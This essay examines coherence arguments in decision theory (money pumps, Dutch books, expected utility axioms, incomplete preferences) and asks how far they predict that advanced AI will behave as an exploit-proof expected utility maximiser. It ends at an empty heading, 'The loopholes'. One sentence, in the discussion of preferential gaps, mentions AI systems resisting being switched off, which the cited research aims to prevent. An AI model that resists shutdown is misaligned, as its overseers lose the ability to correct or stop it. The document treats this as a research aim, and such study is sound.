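# Unexploitability by Available Adversaries: A Relative Version of Coherence Arguments

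## Background: sure loss, expected utility and the question of who the adversary is

Coherence arguments in decision theory connect inconsistency with loss. An agent (a person, company or machine that makes choices) whose preferences or probabilities are inconsistent will find each of a certain set of trades or bets acceptable, even though the whole set leaves it worse off whatever happens. Many philosophers and economists have concluded that rational agents must keep their preferences and probabilities consistent. Since about 2007 some writers on artificial intelligence have used the same arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, because otherwise others could lead it into guaranteed losses. A weaker prediction is that a capable agent will have no inconsistencies that the people and systems it actually meets can exploit, though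 it may have others.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

The usual example involves taxis. In the version in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article from the former online encyclopedia Arbital, an agent in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco, so it pays $50 for a taxi there. It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, so it pays another $50 to go there. But it also prefers Berkeley to San Jose, so it pays a third $50 to return. It has spent $150 and is back where it started, and since its preferences haven't changed, it would pay for the same trip again. No single ride looks like a mistake, because each took the agent somewhere it preferred at a price it was willing to pay. The problem is that the three preferences together form a cycle.

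A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain by its own preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that losing money isn't irrational if the agent doesn't prefer having more of it, so what it loses has to be something it cares about, such as time. Gustafsson also holds that the pump only has to work in some possible situation, whether or not anybody ever sets that situation up. Most of the disagreement between the strong and the weak prediction about AI is about whether a possible situation is enough.

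Probabilities can go wrong in a similar way. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* has a two-bet example. An agent gives probability 0.51 to some statement and also 0.51 to its negation. It will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is false. A bookie sells it both. The agent has paid $1.02 for a pair of tickets that will pay exactly $1, and is down two cents either way. This is a sure loss: a loss that occurs in every possible outcome. (The bookie has to pick the right side. If the agent sold both tickets at those prices, it would make two cents for certain.)

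That inconsistency is easy to spot, because the two numbers should add up to one. Others take more work. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has an example with three tickets, which is easier to follow if the events are rain tomorrow and a cancelled match. The agent prices a $1 ticket on rain at $0.60. It prices a $1 ticket on cancellation, with a full refund if it stays dry, at $0.70. And it prices a $1 ticket on rain and cancellation both happening at $0.20. None of these prices looks odd alone, but the third should be the product of the other two, $0.42. So the adversary sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third:

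| Outcome | Rain tickets | Cancellation tickets | Tickets on both | Adversary's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rain | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| Rain, match goes ahead | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

The general result is the Dutch Book theorem. The probability axioms require that no probability is below zero, that a tautology has probability one, and that the probability of either of two incompatible events is the sum of their probabilities. If an agent's betting prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Conversely, prices that obey the axioms admit no such set, given some restrictions on the bets, such as allowing only a finite number of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes that the loss is guaranteed only if the two sides actually place and settle the bets.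 This may never happen, because an inconsistent agent may not meet a bookie clever enough to offer them.

Passing this test is also a modest achievement. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies the theorem to the probabilities AI models give, warns that a model could be perfectly consistent and still have terrible probabilities and goals.

### Expected utility and the four axioms

Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is half of £10 minus half of £4, or £3. Expected utility theory applies the same calculation to choices in general, with two changes: a number for how much the agent wants each outcome (its utility) replaces the money, and the agent's own degrees of belief replace the coin's known chances. In the notation of Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the expected utility of an act *a* is

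$$EU(a) = \sum_{s \in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

where *S* is the set of ways the world might be, *Cr(s)* is the agent's degree of belief in the state *s*, and *U(s_a)* is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An expected utility maximiser picks the act with the highest total.

Hardly anyone thinks that people carry out this sum. The case for the theory rests on four axioms about preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each:

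- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative is the same prospect C in both cases.

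The taxi agent violates transitivity. Violations of independence are common but less obvious. Most people would take $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million, yet most would also take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning halved, so by independence the answers should match. This pattern is a version of the Allais paradox, and no expected-utility maximizer would show it, whatever utilities it assigned to the sums of money.

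A representation theorem connects the axioms to the formula. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the agent always chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't describe what goes on inside the agent, which may never represent a utility at all. It also doesn't specify what the agent wants, so someone who wants only to collect stamps can satisfy the axioms as well as a philanthropist can. There are several such theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's takes the probabilities as given, while Leonard Savage's derives them from the agent's preferences too.

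Neither theorem mentions money pumps. *There are no coherence theorems*, an online critique of the AI argument, emphasises this point, which is easy to miss because writers on AI have often conflated the theorems with money-pump arguments. For example, Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, described the expected utility theorem as the claim that an agent that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximiser is vulnerable to losing resources for no benefit. The theorem covers only the step from axioms to utilities. Showing that an agent that will not lose money for nothing must satisfy the axioms requires a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, and each argument has its own assumptions.

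### How the arguments reached AI

The betting argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who remarked in passing that anybody who broke the laws of probability could be offered a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. In 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti introduced the word "coherent" for degrees of belief that can't be exploited this way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory of utility in 1944, for cases with objective chances, like roulette. Savage in 1954, and Anscombe and Aumann in 1963, extended it to cases like horse races, where bettors have to supply their own probabilities. The first money pump appeared in 1955, in work by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. As Gustafsson retells it, a candidate for a university job has circular preferences over three contracts, which trade off rank against salary. The dean collects a $20 bribe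 for each switch, and after three switches the candidate holds the original contract and has lost $60. (Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper was about exploitation; its point may have been that the candidate would regret any choice.) The name "money pump" dates from 1965. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied the argument to machines in 2007 and 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed it from 2015, including in a 2016 Stanford talk that MIRI published as *AI Alignment*.

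### The full argument and the relative one

Bales states the argument about AI carefully, in order to criticise it. Its core is two premises:

1. An agent that violates any of the axioms is exploitable, in that somebody could offer it a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.

If both are true, advanced AI will be fully coherent, meaning that it will satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and of probability in all possible situations. By the representation theorem, it will then act as if it were maximising expected utility.

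The usual argument for the second premise is that a great deal of effort goes into making AI systems competent. Developers work on it directly, more capable systems displace less capable ones, and AI increasingly helps with the work. Paying for a series of trades that leaves a system where it started is a form of incompetence, so this effort should tend to remove it.

Omohundro had a more specific reason, which also includes the weaker prediction. Adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, so markets push their participants towards rationality, and natural selection does something similar to animals. But this pressure removes only the flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. Omohundro (2007) said in *Foresight Vision Talk* that "Evolution only fixes the bugs that are currently being exploited," so humans are quite rational in situations that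 came up often in their evolutionary past and much less so in new ones. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that a self-improving AI would instead examine its own design, consider every possible vulnerability, and remove them all if that didn't take too many resources.

On this view, evolution and markets produce one kind of coherence and self-improvement produces another. The relative version of the coherence argument is the proposal that we should expect only the first kind from a capable agent, including an AI. An agent is relatively coherent if it has no inconsistency that an available adversary, meaning a person or system it will actually deal with, can turn into a guaranteed profit. Bales suggests something close to this as a fallback. Perhaps AI will behave like an expected utility maximiser only where exploitation is most likely, which in a world of humans might mean being immune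 to whatever humans can exploit. Yudkowsky makes a related argument about which inconsistencies humans would be able to see.

### Four things to fix about the adversary

The relative claim is too vague to test as it stands. The taxi agent could be safe with one taxi company and bankrupt within a week with another. Anyone using the claim has to specify what the adversary knows, what it can compute, which offers it controls, and how large a loss counts.

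A company that wants to drive the agent in circles needs to know, or be able to find out, that the agent's preferences are circular. Some adversaries will know a lot more. Bales raises the possibility that an adversary gets hold of an AI's source code, which has no close parallel in dealings between humans. But if the loss is to count as a sign of inconsistency, the adversary's knowledge must also be limited. Gustafsson doesn't allow the exploiter to rely on any knowledge of what will happen that the agent lacks, because losing to someone better informed needn't be irrational.

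A bookie also needs enough computing power to find a Dutch book. In the two-ticket example, the bookie adds two numbers, but in the rain example, the bookie has to notice that three prices don't multiply correctly and then work out how many of each ticket to trade. With thousands of prices on logically connected events, a Dutch book may exist that nobody available can find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme case in which making the book would require knowing a very complicated logical truth.

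The adversary's control over offers matters just as much. A taxi company that serves only the route between Berkeley and San Francisco can collect its $50 once, and then the agent stays where it is. In Bales's example, an AI has exploitable preferences about a rare mineral, but an adversary who has none of the mineral can't exploit them. Whether the agent can refuse to bet also matters. If it must post prices and accept any bet at those prices, with the opponent choosing the direction and the stake, inconsistent prices can bankrupt it, but the same prices may cost it nothing if it can refuse.

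Finally, some losses are too small to be worth preventing. Two cents is a sure loss, but an agent might reasonably ignore it unless somebody can repeat the trade a million times. Fixing an inconsistency takes effort that could go into something else, such as learning more about the stock market. Bales gives the example of company boards, many of which decide by majority vote. Majority voting can produce circular preferences even when no member's own preferences are circular. With three members and three options, two members may prefer X to Y, a different two Y to Z, and another two Z to X. Boards keep voting this way in a ruthless commercial environment. Bales presumes that the exploitability does little harm in practice, or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm.

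The strength of the claim depends heavily on these settings. If the adversary knows everything the agent knows and can compute and offer anything, and if any loss counts, then relative coherence is immunity to every money pump and Dutch book. That is the same as full coherence, provided the first premise above is true. At the other extreme, if the adversary can do nothing, every agent is relatively coherent, including the one in the taxi.

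An agent can lose money going in circles even without an adversary. In the original taxi story, the drivers just take the agent where it asks to go and aren't trying to exploit it. Bales accepts that ordinary events could sometimes cause such losses, but thinks this gives an agent reason to seek only limited immunity. Ordinary events will trigger some inconsistencies by chance, while an adversary can search for any of them.

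### Narrow exploitability and broad exploitation

So far "exploitable" has meant open to a sure loss because of the structure of one's own preferences or probabilities. In ordinary speech, exploitation is broader and covers being taken advantage of by any means, including lies, pressure and superior knowledge. Bales observes that most real exploitation is of this broader sort. Fraudsters give people false information, employers use economic power, investors profit from understanding the market better than others do, and states threaten military action. Satisfying the axioms does not protect an agent against any of these.

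Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.5 to each side of a coin toss and pays 50 cents for a $1 ticket on heads. The seller has already seen the coin land tails. The agent will lose, and will lose every time if the seller can keep doing this, even though its probabilities are consistent. This is not a Dutch book, because as far as the agent knew, the ticket might have paid out. Professional traders constantly worry about this kind of loss. It is one reason real market makers don't buy and sell at a single price, as the agents in Dutch-book examples do. If somebody wants to buy, that is evidence that the price is too low.

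A useful check is whether the adversary could have won without lying, making threats, or knowing anything relevant that the agent didn't. For example, an AI system running a shop might accept a discount code that a customer invented and sell at a loss. That is exploitation in the broad sense, but the system's preferences may still be coherent. If the system instead sells an item for $10 and then buys it back from the same customer for $12, though nothing has changed in between, that looks like a money pump. Real cases are often mixed, since a customer might use a false story to get the system to quote inconsistent prices.

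## Philosophical arguments: what each money pump requires of the adversary

Gustafsson defends each of the four axioms with a separate argument, and each argument requires something different of the adversary. The rules favour the agent, which knows every offer in advance, keeps the same preferences throughout, and can always refuse everything and leave with what it had. If its preferences still make it pay for something it could have kept for free, Gustafsson counts those preferences as irrational. The taxi pump fails under these rules, and the pumps that still work need a much better-placed adversary than a taxi company.

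### Circular preferences

The job candidate from the 1955 story prefers a full professorship (A) to an associate one (B), B to an assistant one (C), and C to A. In the standard pump, the dean offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B at a price of $20. A candidate who considers each offer on its own accepts all three.

A candidate who knows the schedule can reason backwards from the third offer, where they would pay to get A back. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A and $20 less, and they prefer C to that. So they take C at the first offer, refuse the second, and pay the dean nothing.

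The dean does better by asking for the money first:

1. Pay $20 to keep A, and the offers stop.
2. If the candidate refuses, swap A for B, free of charge.
3. If the candidate refuses that too, swap A for C, free of charge.

At the third offer the candidate would take C. So refusing the second offer means getting C, and since they prefer B to C, they would take B. So refusing the first offer means getting B, and they would rather have A, even for $20, so they pay. Refusing all three offers would have kept the professorship for free, but the candidate knows they wouldn't refuse all three.

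Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump, and prefers it to an older scheme in which the exploiter repeats refused offers. The older scheme works only if the agent still trusts its own future rationality after making a mistake, which is a lot to assume. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need this assumption because the payment ends the game. If small extra payments don't change the agent's preferences, the agent pays over $1 million in a longer version.

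The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a defence called self-regulation. Roughly, the agent avoids any path that could lead to an outcome it would have rejected if it had chosen among all the outcomes at the start. Nobody would pick "A minus $20" from a list that includes A, so the candidate refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that refusing is still irrational, by the same backward reasoning. Ahmed's answer is that the agent avoids exploitation all the same, and Gustafsson dismisses this as irrelevant to whether circular preferences are irrational. That seems right, but it is highly relevant to whether anybody can make money from them. (Gustafsson does have a pump that catches self-regulating agents. It needs an agent that starts out holding a gamble over all three contracts.)

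Transitivity also rules out milder patterns than a full cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth can't taste one extra lump of sugar but can taste two. Three lumps are better than one, but two lumps are as good as either. These preferences contain no cycle, so the adversary has to create one by setting prices, such as nothing for one lump, one cent for two and two cents for three. The drinker now prefers one lump to two, because it tastes the same and is cheaper, and two lumps to three for the same reason. But they still prefer three lumps to one, as long as the sweeter taste is worth more than two cents to them, so the upfront pump works as before. Gustafsson admits that this route assumes a small part of transitivity, that any price difference breaks a tie, and gives a second argument that uses gambles on three events instead.

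### Independence

The Allais preferences described earlier violate independence: the agent takes the certain $1 million, but switches to the $5 million gamble once all the chances are halved. In Arbital's article, Yudkowsky gets two pennies out of this agent with a switch:

1. The switch starts at A. In a minute, somebody will flip a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing. On tails it gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if the switch is at B.
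2. Before the flip, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million. The agent pays a penny to move the switch to B.
3. The coin lands tails. Now A is a certain $1 million and B is a 90% chance of $5 million. The agent pays another penny to move the switch back.

The agent has paid two cents, and the switch is back where it started. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have paid one cent and gained nothing. Either way, it does worse than an agent that never touched the switch.

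Foresight blocks this one too. An agent that expects the second offer can see that the first penny buys nothing, because on tails it will only move the switch back. Gustafsson again fixes the problem by putting the payment first. In general terms, the pump works on any agent with

$$A \succ B \quad\text{and}\quad pB+(1-p)C \;\succ\; pA+(1-p)C$$

where the curved sign means "is preferred to" and *p* is a probability between 0 and 1. In the Allais case, A is the certain million, B is the 90% chance of $5 million, C is nothing and *p* is one half.

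The agent starts with a 45% chance of $5 million. The adversary offers not to propose a trade later if the agent pays a penny. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, its chance of $5 million rises to 90%, and the adversary will offer to swap that for a guaranteed $1 million. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing in effect leaves it with a 50% chance of $1 million. It prefers its original 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays the penny.

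This pump doesn't assume completeness or transitivity. But the representation theorem requires a slightly stronger form of independence, which also forbids indifference between the two diluted gambles when the agent prefers A to B. Gustafsson has to assume both completeness and transitivity to get that stronger form. Another pump works against agents who have Allais preferences between whole gambles but no preference between A and B themselves. In that version, a chance event decides which of the two Allais choices the agent will face, and the adversary has to be ready to trade in either case.

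### Continuity

Gustafsson's example of a continuity violation is somebody who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar, however small. Bales works through what an adversary can do with this. The agent has

$$A \succ B \succ C \quad\text{and}\quad B \succ pA+(1-p)C \quad\text{for every } p \text{ strictly between 0 and 1}$$

Suppose the agent would still prefer A to B if A cost a penny. Since it prefers B to any gamble between A and C, it also prefers A minus a penny to any such gamble. If it holds one of these gambles, it will pay a penny to swap the gamble for A, whether the risk of C is 10%, 0.01% or smaller still.

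This looks foolish, but the agent gets something for its penny every time, and it might have ended up with C if it hadn't paid, so there is no sure loss. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and concludes that nobody has an exploitability argument for continuity. Gustafsson more or less agrees, calling the argument almost a money pump. The argument needs an extra principle, that an agent shouldn't pay a fixed amount for a change arbitrarily close to no change, and Gustafsson is less sure of this principle than of the ordinary one. Gustafsson also mentions a decision rule, stochastic leximin, that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms and can't lead to a sure loss in any money pump.

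So an agent can fall short of full coherence by violating continuity and still be immune to sure loss, even against an adversary with no limits. The first premise of the argument about AI, that violating any axiom makes an agent exploitable, is therefore false for continuity.

### Sticking to a plan

The upfront pumps work because the agent can't rely on itself to refuse later offers. One remedy, which philosophers call resolute choice, is to decide at the start to refuse every offer and then do so. Gustafsson finds six versions of it in the literature and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments.

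In the bluntest version, the agent follows its plan even though it would prefer not to when the time comes. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences at that moment already include everything it cares about. One could object that the agent might care about keeping to its plans, or about not being a money pump. Gustafsson answers that having made a plan isn't in itself a reason to follow it, and that a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost.

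The agent might instead bind itself not to accept the later offers. Gustafsson points out that this adds an option the original set-up didn't include. If binding itself costs enough, the agent won't do it, and the pump works again. Stipulating such a cost may be a fair way to test the preferences, but a real adversary has to find an agent that actually faces it.

Or the agent might change its preferences when it foresees the pump, so that it now likes A best. Gustafsson counts this as a victory for the money-pump argument, since the agent had to give up its old preferences to escape. For the same reason, Gustafsson isn't worried by the experimental finding that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously. But such an agent gives up a preference cycle only when somebody is about to exploit it and can keep all its other cycles indefinitely, so it is relatively coherent but need not be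 fully coherent.

The mildest version is to keep to a plan unless one prefers to deviate. This lets an agent with incomplete preferences avoid the money pump, because it has no preference for deviating, but it doesn't help an agent with circular preferences, which does prefer to deviate.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If somebody were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap. Agents with imprecise probabilities often have such gaps.

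The simplest pump for such an agent has two trades. The agent starts with the egg. The adversary offers the album for the egg, and then the egg for the album plus $1. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may accept both and end up paying $1 for the egg it started with. But it may just as well stop after the first trade or refuse to begin. Gustafsson, who calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump, agrees that it is a poor way to make money, because the adversary might end up with an egg instead of an album.

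Gustafsson's improved version has four offers, and the agent still starts with the egg:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg, and the offers stop.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg, and the offers stop.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

It also assumes that the agent is cautious, meaning that it won't risk a worse outcome when there is no chance of a better one. The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer. So if it refuses the third, it risks paying $1 for an album it could have had for free, with no chance of anything it prefers to the album. It would therefore take the album at the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. If it refuses the first offer, it risks paying $2 instead of $1, again with no chance of anything it prefers, so it pays the $1.

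Thornley replies that the agent can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that reaches the fourth offer has turned down a free album, so it won't pay for one, and it keeps the egg. It won't pay $2 either, because it has refused to pay $1. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to having the egg or the album without paying, so the agent has nothing to be cautious about.

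Thornley defends the rule by arguing that it never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can reason backwards. Suppose the agent turns down X and later has to choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The rule forbids Y, which conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Since both options are worse than X, an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

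Gustafsson considers a rule of this kind, as the mildest version of resolute choice, and accepts that it would block the pump if rationality required it, but denies that rationality does. By the fourth offer the free album is gone, and the agent has no preference between the two things it can still get, so it isn't irrational to pick either. This may be correct, but an agent can follow the rule even if rationality doesn't require it, and then the adversary gets nothing. To follow the rule, the agent needs to remember what it has refused.

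Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), gives a formal version. At each point the agent considers the plans it still finds acceptable, and picks any of them that wasn't strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even by chance. The results depend on how far the agent looks ahead:

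- An agent that doesn't look ahead is already unexploitable when there is no uncertainty, if it has no cycles. (A cycle here includes a chain of indifferences with one strict preference in it.)
- An agent that plans ahead using Petersen's rule is also opportunistic. This holds under uncertainty too, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- An agent that combines the rule with backward reasoning doesn't need that last condition.

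John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, meaning that the agent could have done better by its own standards. In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth suggested treating an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents who disagree. The subagents might gain by making a deal in advance, and the agent would then act on more complete preferences than it started with. Wentworth hadn't worked through the mathematics, and Petersen replied that the theorems exclude any such gain. Even if the gain were possible, an adversary couldn't profit from the agent's failure to obtain it.

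Wentworth's other objection is that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences. This matters to both of them because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Petersen answers that the agent's choices don't fit any complete ranking. Offered the egg, the egg plus $1 and the album, it might take the album today and the egg plus $1 tomorrow. Wentworth seems right that the agent is predictable once it has picked a plan, but its choice when it faces the same options again still seems unpredictable, as Petersen argues.

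Bales suspects in a footnote that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model AI behaviour, but doesn't argue for this. The suspicion may come partly from treating preferences as dispositions to choose. For now, the arguments on the other side are more detailed, and they suggest that an agent can keep its preferences incomplete without losing anything to an adversary.

Thornley also concludes that if we give up completeness, money pumps don't support any of the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for those axioms assume completeness. This is true of the axioms in their full strength, but money pumps still support weaker versions. Gustafsson's pump against circular preferences doesn't assume completeness, and neither does the one in which the agent pays to avoid an offer of a million dollars. Rohin Shah made a related point in reply to Thornley, with a short theorem.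 If an agent will pay to move from one world to a second and from there to a third, and will return to the first for free, then somebody can profit by leading it around the cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem and noted that it excludes only cycles.

### What the adversary needs

| Pump | Must know | Must own | Must control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard cycle | The cycle and what each step is worth | B and C | The order of offers, against an agent that doesn't look ahead |
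| Upfront cycle | The same | B and C, in case the agent refuses to pay | The order of offers, and whether they stop after payment |
| Allais switch | Both Allais preferences | The switch | Offers both before and after the coin flip, against an agent that doesn't look ahead |
| Upfront independence pump | Both Allais preferences | The $1 million | Whether the agent gets the later offer |
| Continuity (no sure loss) | That the agent won't accept any risk of C | A for certain, to exchange for the gamble | The size of the risk |
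| Two-trade pump for gaps | The gap and its width | The album | Both offers, but not what the agent does |
| Four-offer pump for gaps | The gap and its width on both sides | The album | The order of offers, against a cautious agent with no rule about refused options |

In the pumps that work against agents with foresight, the adversary never hands over the goods, because the agent pays to avoid reaching that point. The dean doesn't give up contract B or C, and nobody pays out the million dollars. But the agent has to believe that the adversary would make the offers. If the adversary is bluffing, it is exploiting a false belief, which is exploitation only in the broad sense.

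The adversary also needs a near-monopoly if the agent looks ahead, because such an agent pays to prevent later offers. If a second dean can make the same offers, paying the first achieves nothing, and the candidate will foresee that. Competition does less to protect agents without foresight, since any taxi company can sell them the next ride. So the adversary can profit either by finding an agent that doesn't look ahead or by controlling everything a forward-looking agent will be offered.

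### The missing bookmaker

Dutch book arguments face a similar old objection, suggested by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point about unplaced bets. There may be no clever bookmaker, and if there is one, the agent may decline to bet.

The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that inconsistent prices also create what he calls good books, sets of bets that guarantee the agent a gain. The agent in the earlier two-ticket example is sure to gain if it sells both tickets instead of buying them. If the possibility of a Dutch book counts against the agent, why doesn't the possibility of a good book count in its favour? Hájek's solution is to consider every bet the agent thinks is fair or better than fair. Consistent agents can then have good books too, for instance if somebody offers them both tickets at 45 cents each, but only inconsistent agents can have Dutch books. This repairs the argument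 about rationality, but whether an inconsistent agent actually gets a Dutch book or a good book still depends on who bets with it.

Brian Skyrms, Brad Armendt and David Christensen reply to the objection that the argument doesn't need a bookmaker, because the Dutch book only reveals an inconsistency that was already there. A ticket on a statement together with a ticket on its negation is worth exactly $1. The agent values the two tickets at $1.02 but a dollar bill at $1, which is a mistake whether or not anybody sells tickets. Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), compares this with logic. Even when no gambling is involved, it is a defect to believe P while disbelieving "P or Q", and it seems to be much the same defect to be more confident of P than of "P or Q".

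Gustafsson similarly argues that if a set of preferences would force an agent to do something irrational in one possible situation, then the preferences are irrational in every situation. Otherwise, whether an agent was rational would depend on which offers it happened to get. The chance of ever meeting a money pump is therefore irrelevant. Gustafsson adds that the argument isn't meant to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects.

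This is a good defence of a norm of rationality, but it doesn't support the prediction that developers and competitors will eliminate an AI system's inconsistencies. That prediction assumes that the inconsistencies cause the system losses. If an inconsistency never causes a loss, developers and competitors have no reason to fix it and may never notice it, however irrational it is. The system might still remove it because it values consistency for its own sake, but that is a claim about the system's motives, and money pumps provide no evidence for it.

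So anyone who uses these arguments to predict what AI will do has to either argue that a bookmaker will be present or find a loss that doesn't require one. A note in Arbital's article allows for the second option, since the lost penny can stand for time that the agent wastes and nobody else gains. The first option requires someone who can run the pump in practice, not just in principle. For example, a prediction that AI will satisfy independence requires either many systems that don't look ahead, or adversaries with enough control over their offers to exploit systems that do look ahead.

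## The argument that advanced AI will look coherent to humans

Yudkowsky's argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* doesn't need a bookmaker. It requires only that inconsistencies waste something, whether or not anybody else profits, and that whoever is improving the AI can notice the waste. The conclusion is also weaker than full coherence. Yudkowsky accepts that advanced AI will have some inconsistencies, but thinks humans won't be able to say in advance what they are. The argument in Arbital has roughly these premises:

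1. Violations of the axioms cost the agent something. It pays for taxi rides that take it nowhere, or pays to throw a switch and pays again to throw it back.
2. If humans can predict a violation, then predicting it is cheap. An advanced AI, or whoever is training it, could make the same prediction and find a better alternative at little cost.
3. Strong and general optimisation removes behaviour that costs an agent something when a clearly better alternative is cheap to compute.
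4. Advanced AI will have gone through strong and general optimisation.

It follows that humans won't be able to predict any particular violation in an advanced AI's behaviour, other things being equal.

The third premise fills a gap in Omohundro's version. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical assessment of that version, objects that even if every other kind of agent is exploitable, the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that anything will drive an AI to maximise expected utility. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, lists three things that might: the agent has a reason to reform its own preferences, its makers have a reason to build or select more coherent agents, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. None of these requires anyone to care about coherence itself. For example, programmers who have never heard of transitivity will still want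 to stop their AI if they see it spending $150 on circular taxi rides.

These pressures don't all remove the same flaws, though. An agent can reform only the preferences it can tell are causing trouble. Developers mostly fix flaws that show up in the results they look at. Competition removes only the flaws that rivals are currently exploiting, as Omohundro said of markets and evolution.

*Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, by Yudkowsky and Bagiński, gives two reasons for the fourth premise, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of producing a powerful AI involve a lot of optimisation, and a powerful AI would go on to optimise itself. An exception would have to avoid both. For example, developers might run known algorithms with a lot of computing power and then somehow stop the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents.

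### The lemma example and two versions of the conclusion

The conclusion is about what humans can predict because perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has. Yudkowsky illustrates this on Arbital with a mathematical example, given here with made-up numbers. Somebody asks an AI how likely it is that a difficult statement A is true, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that A and another statement B are both true. B is a lemma that makes A much easier to prove, and now that the AI has thought of B, it answers 50%.

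Two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either one is alone. The AI never believed otherwise at any one moment, because thinking of B also raised its probability for A. But its earlier and later answers are inconsistent with each other, and it got no new outside evidence between them.

A bookie who foresaw this could buy a $1 ticket on A from the AI for 30 cents, then mention B and sell the AI a $1 ticket on both statements for 50 cents. The first ticket pays out whenever the second does, so the bookie keeps at least 20 cents whether or not A and B are true. The bookie only needs to know that mentioning B will raise the AI's price. To be safe from every bookie of this kind, the AI would have to think of every useful lemma before naming any price.

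Yudkowsky suggests two versions of the conclusion that might survive this problem. One is that advanced AI will, as far as humans can tell, strictly obey some bounded theory of rationality that includes rules for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but admits that there is a large gap where the theory should be. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes an attempt at something similar. The group wants an efficient method for estimating mathematical quantities from arguments about them. The estimates should fit together, so that the estimate for X + Y equals the sum of the estimates for X and Y. The group has since added the condition that the method shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Its earlier work left open whether a suitable method exists.

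The other version is that humans won't be able to predict any specific large violation, such as the one about A and B. The AI can predict and eliminate any violation simple enough for humans to predict, and a violation large enough for humans to care about does enough damage to be worth eliminating. Yudkowsky thinks any practical conclusions should probably rest on this version.

This version is compatible with many violations. Someone who has written a long book can be nearly certain that it contains a typo without knowing which page it is on.

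Whether an AI looks coherent also depends on who is trying to predict its errors. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you if it makes no errors that you can systematically predict. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you shouldn't expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could have used your reasoning to correct the estimate itself. Similarly, an ordinary player who thinks a chess program has blundered should assume the move is better than it looks, while a grandmaster with hours to study the position might be right that it is a blunder. An AI could therefore look coherent to its users and incoherent to a specialist who spends a month testing it.

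### The loopholes

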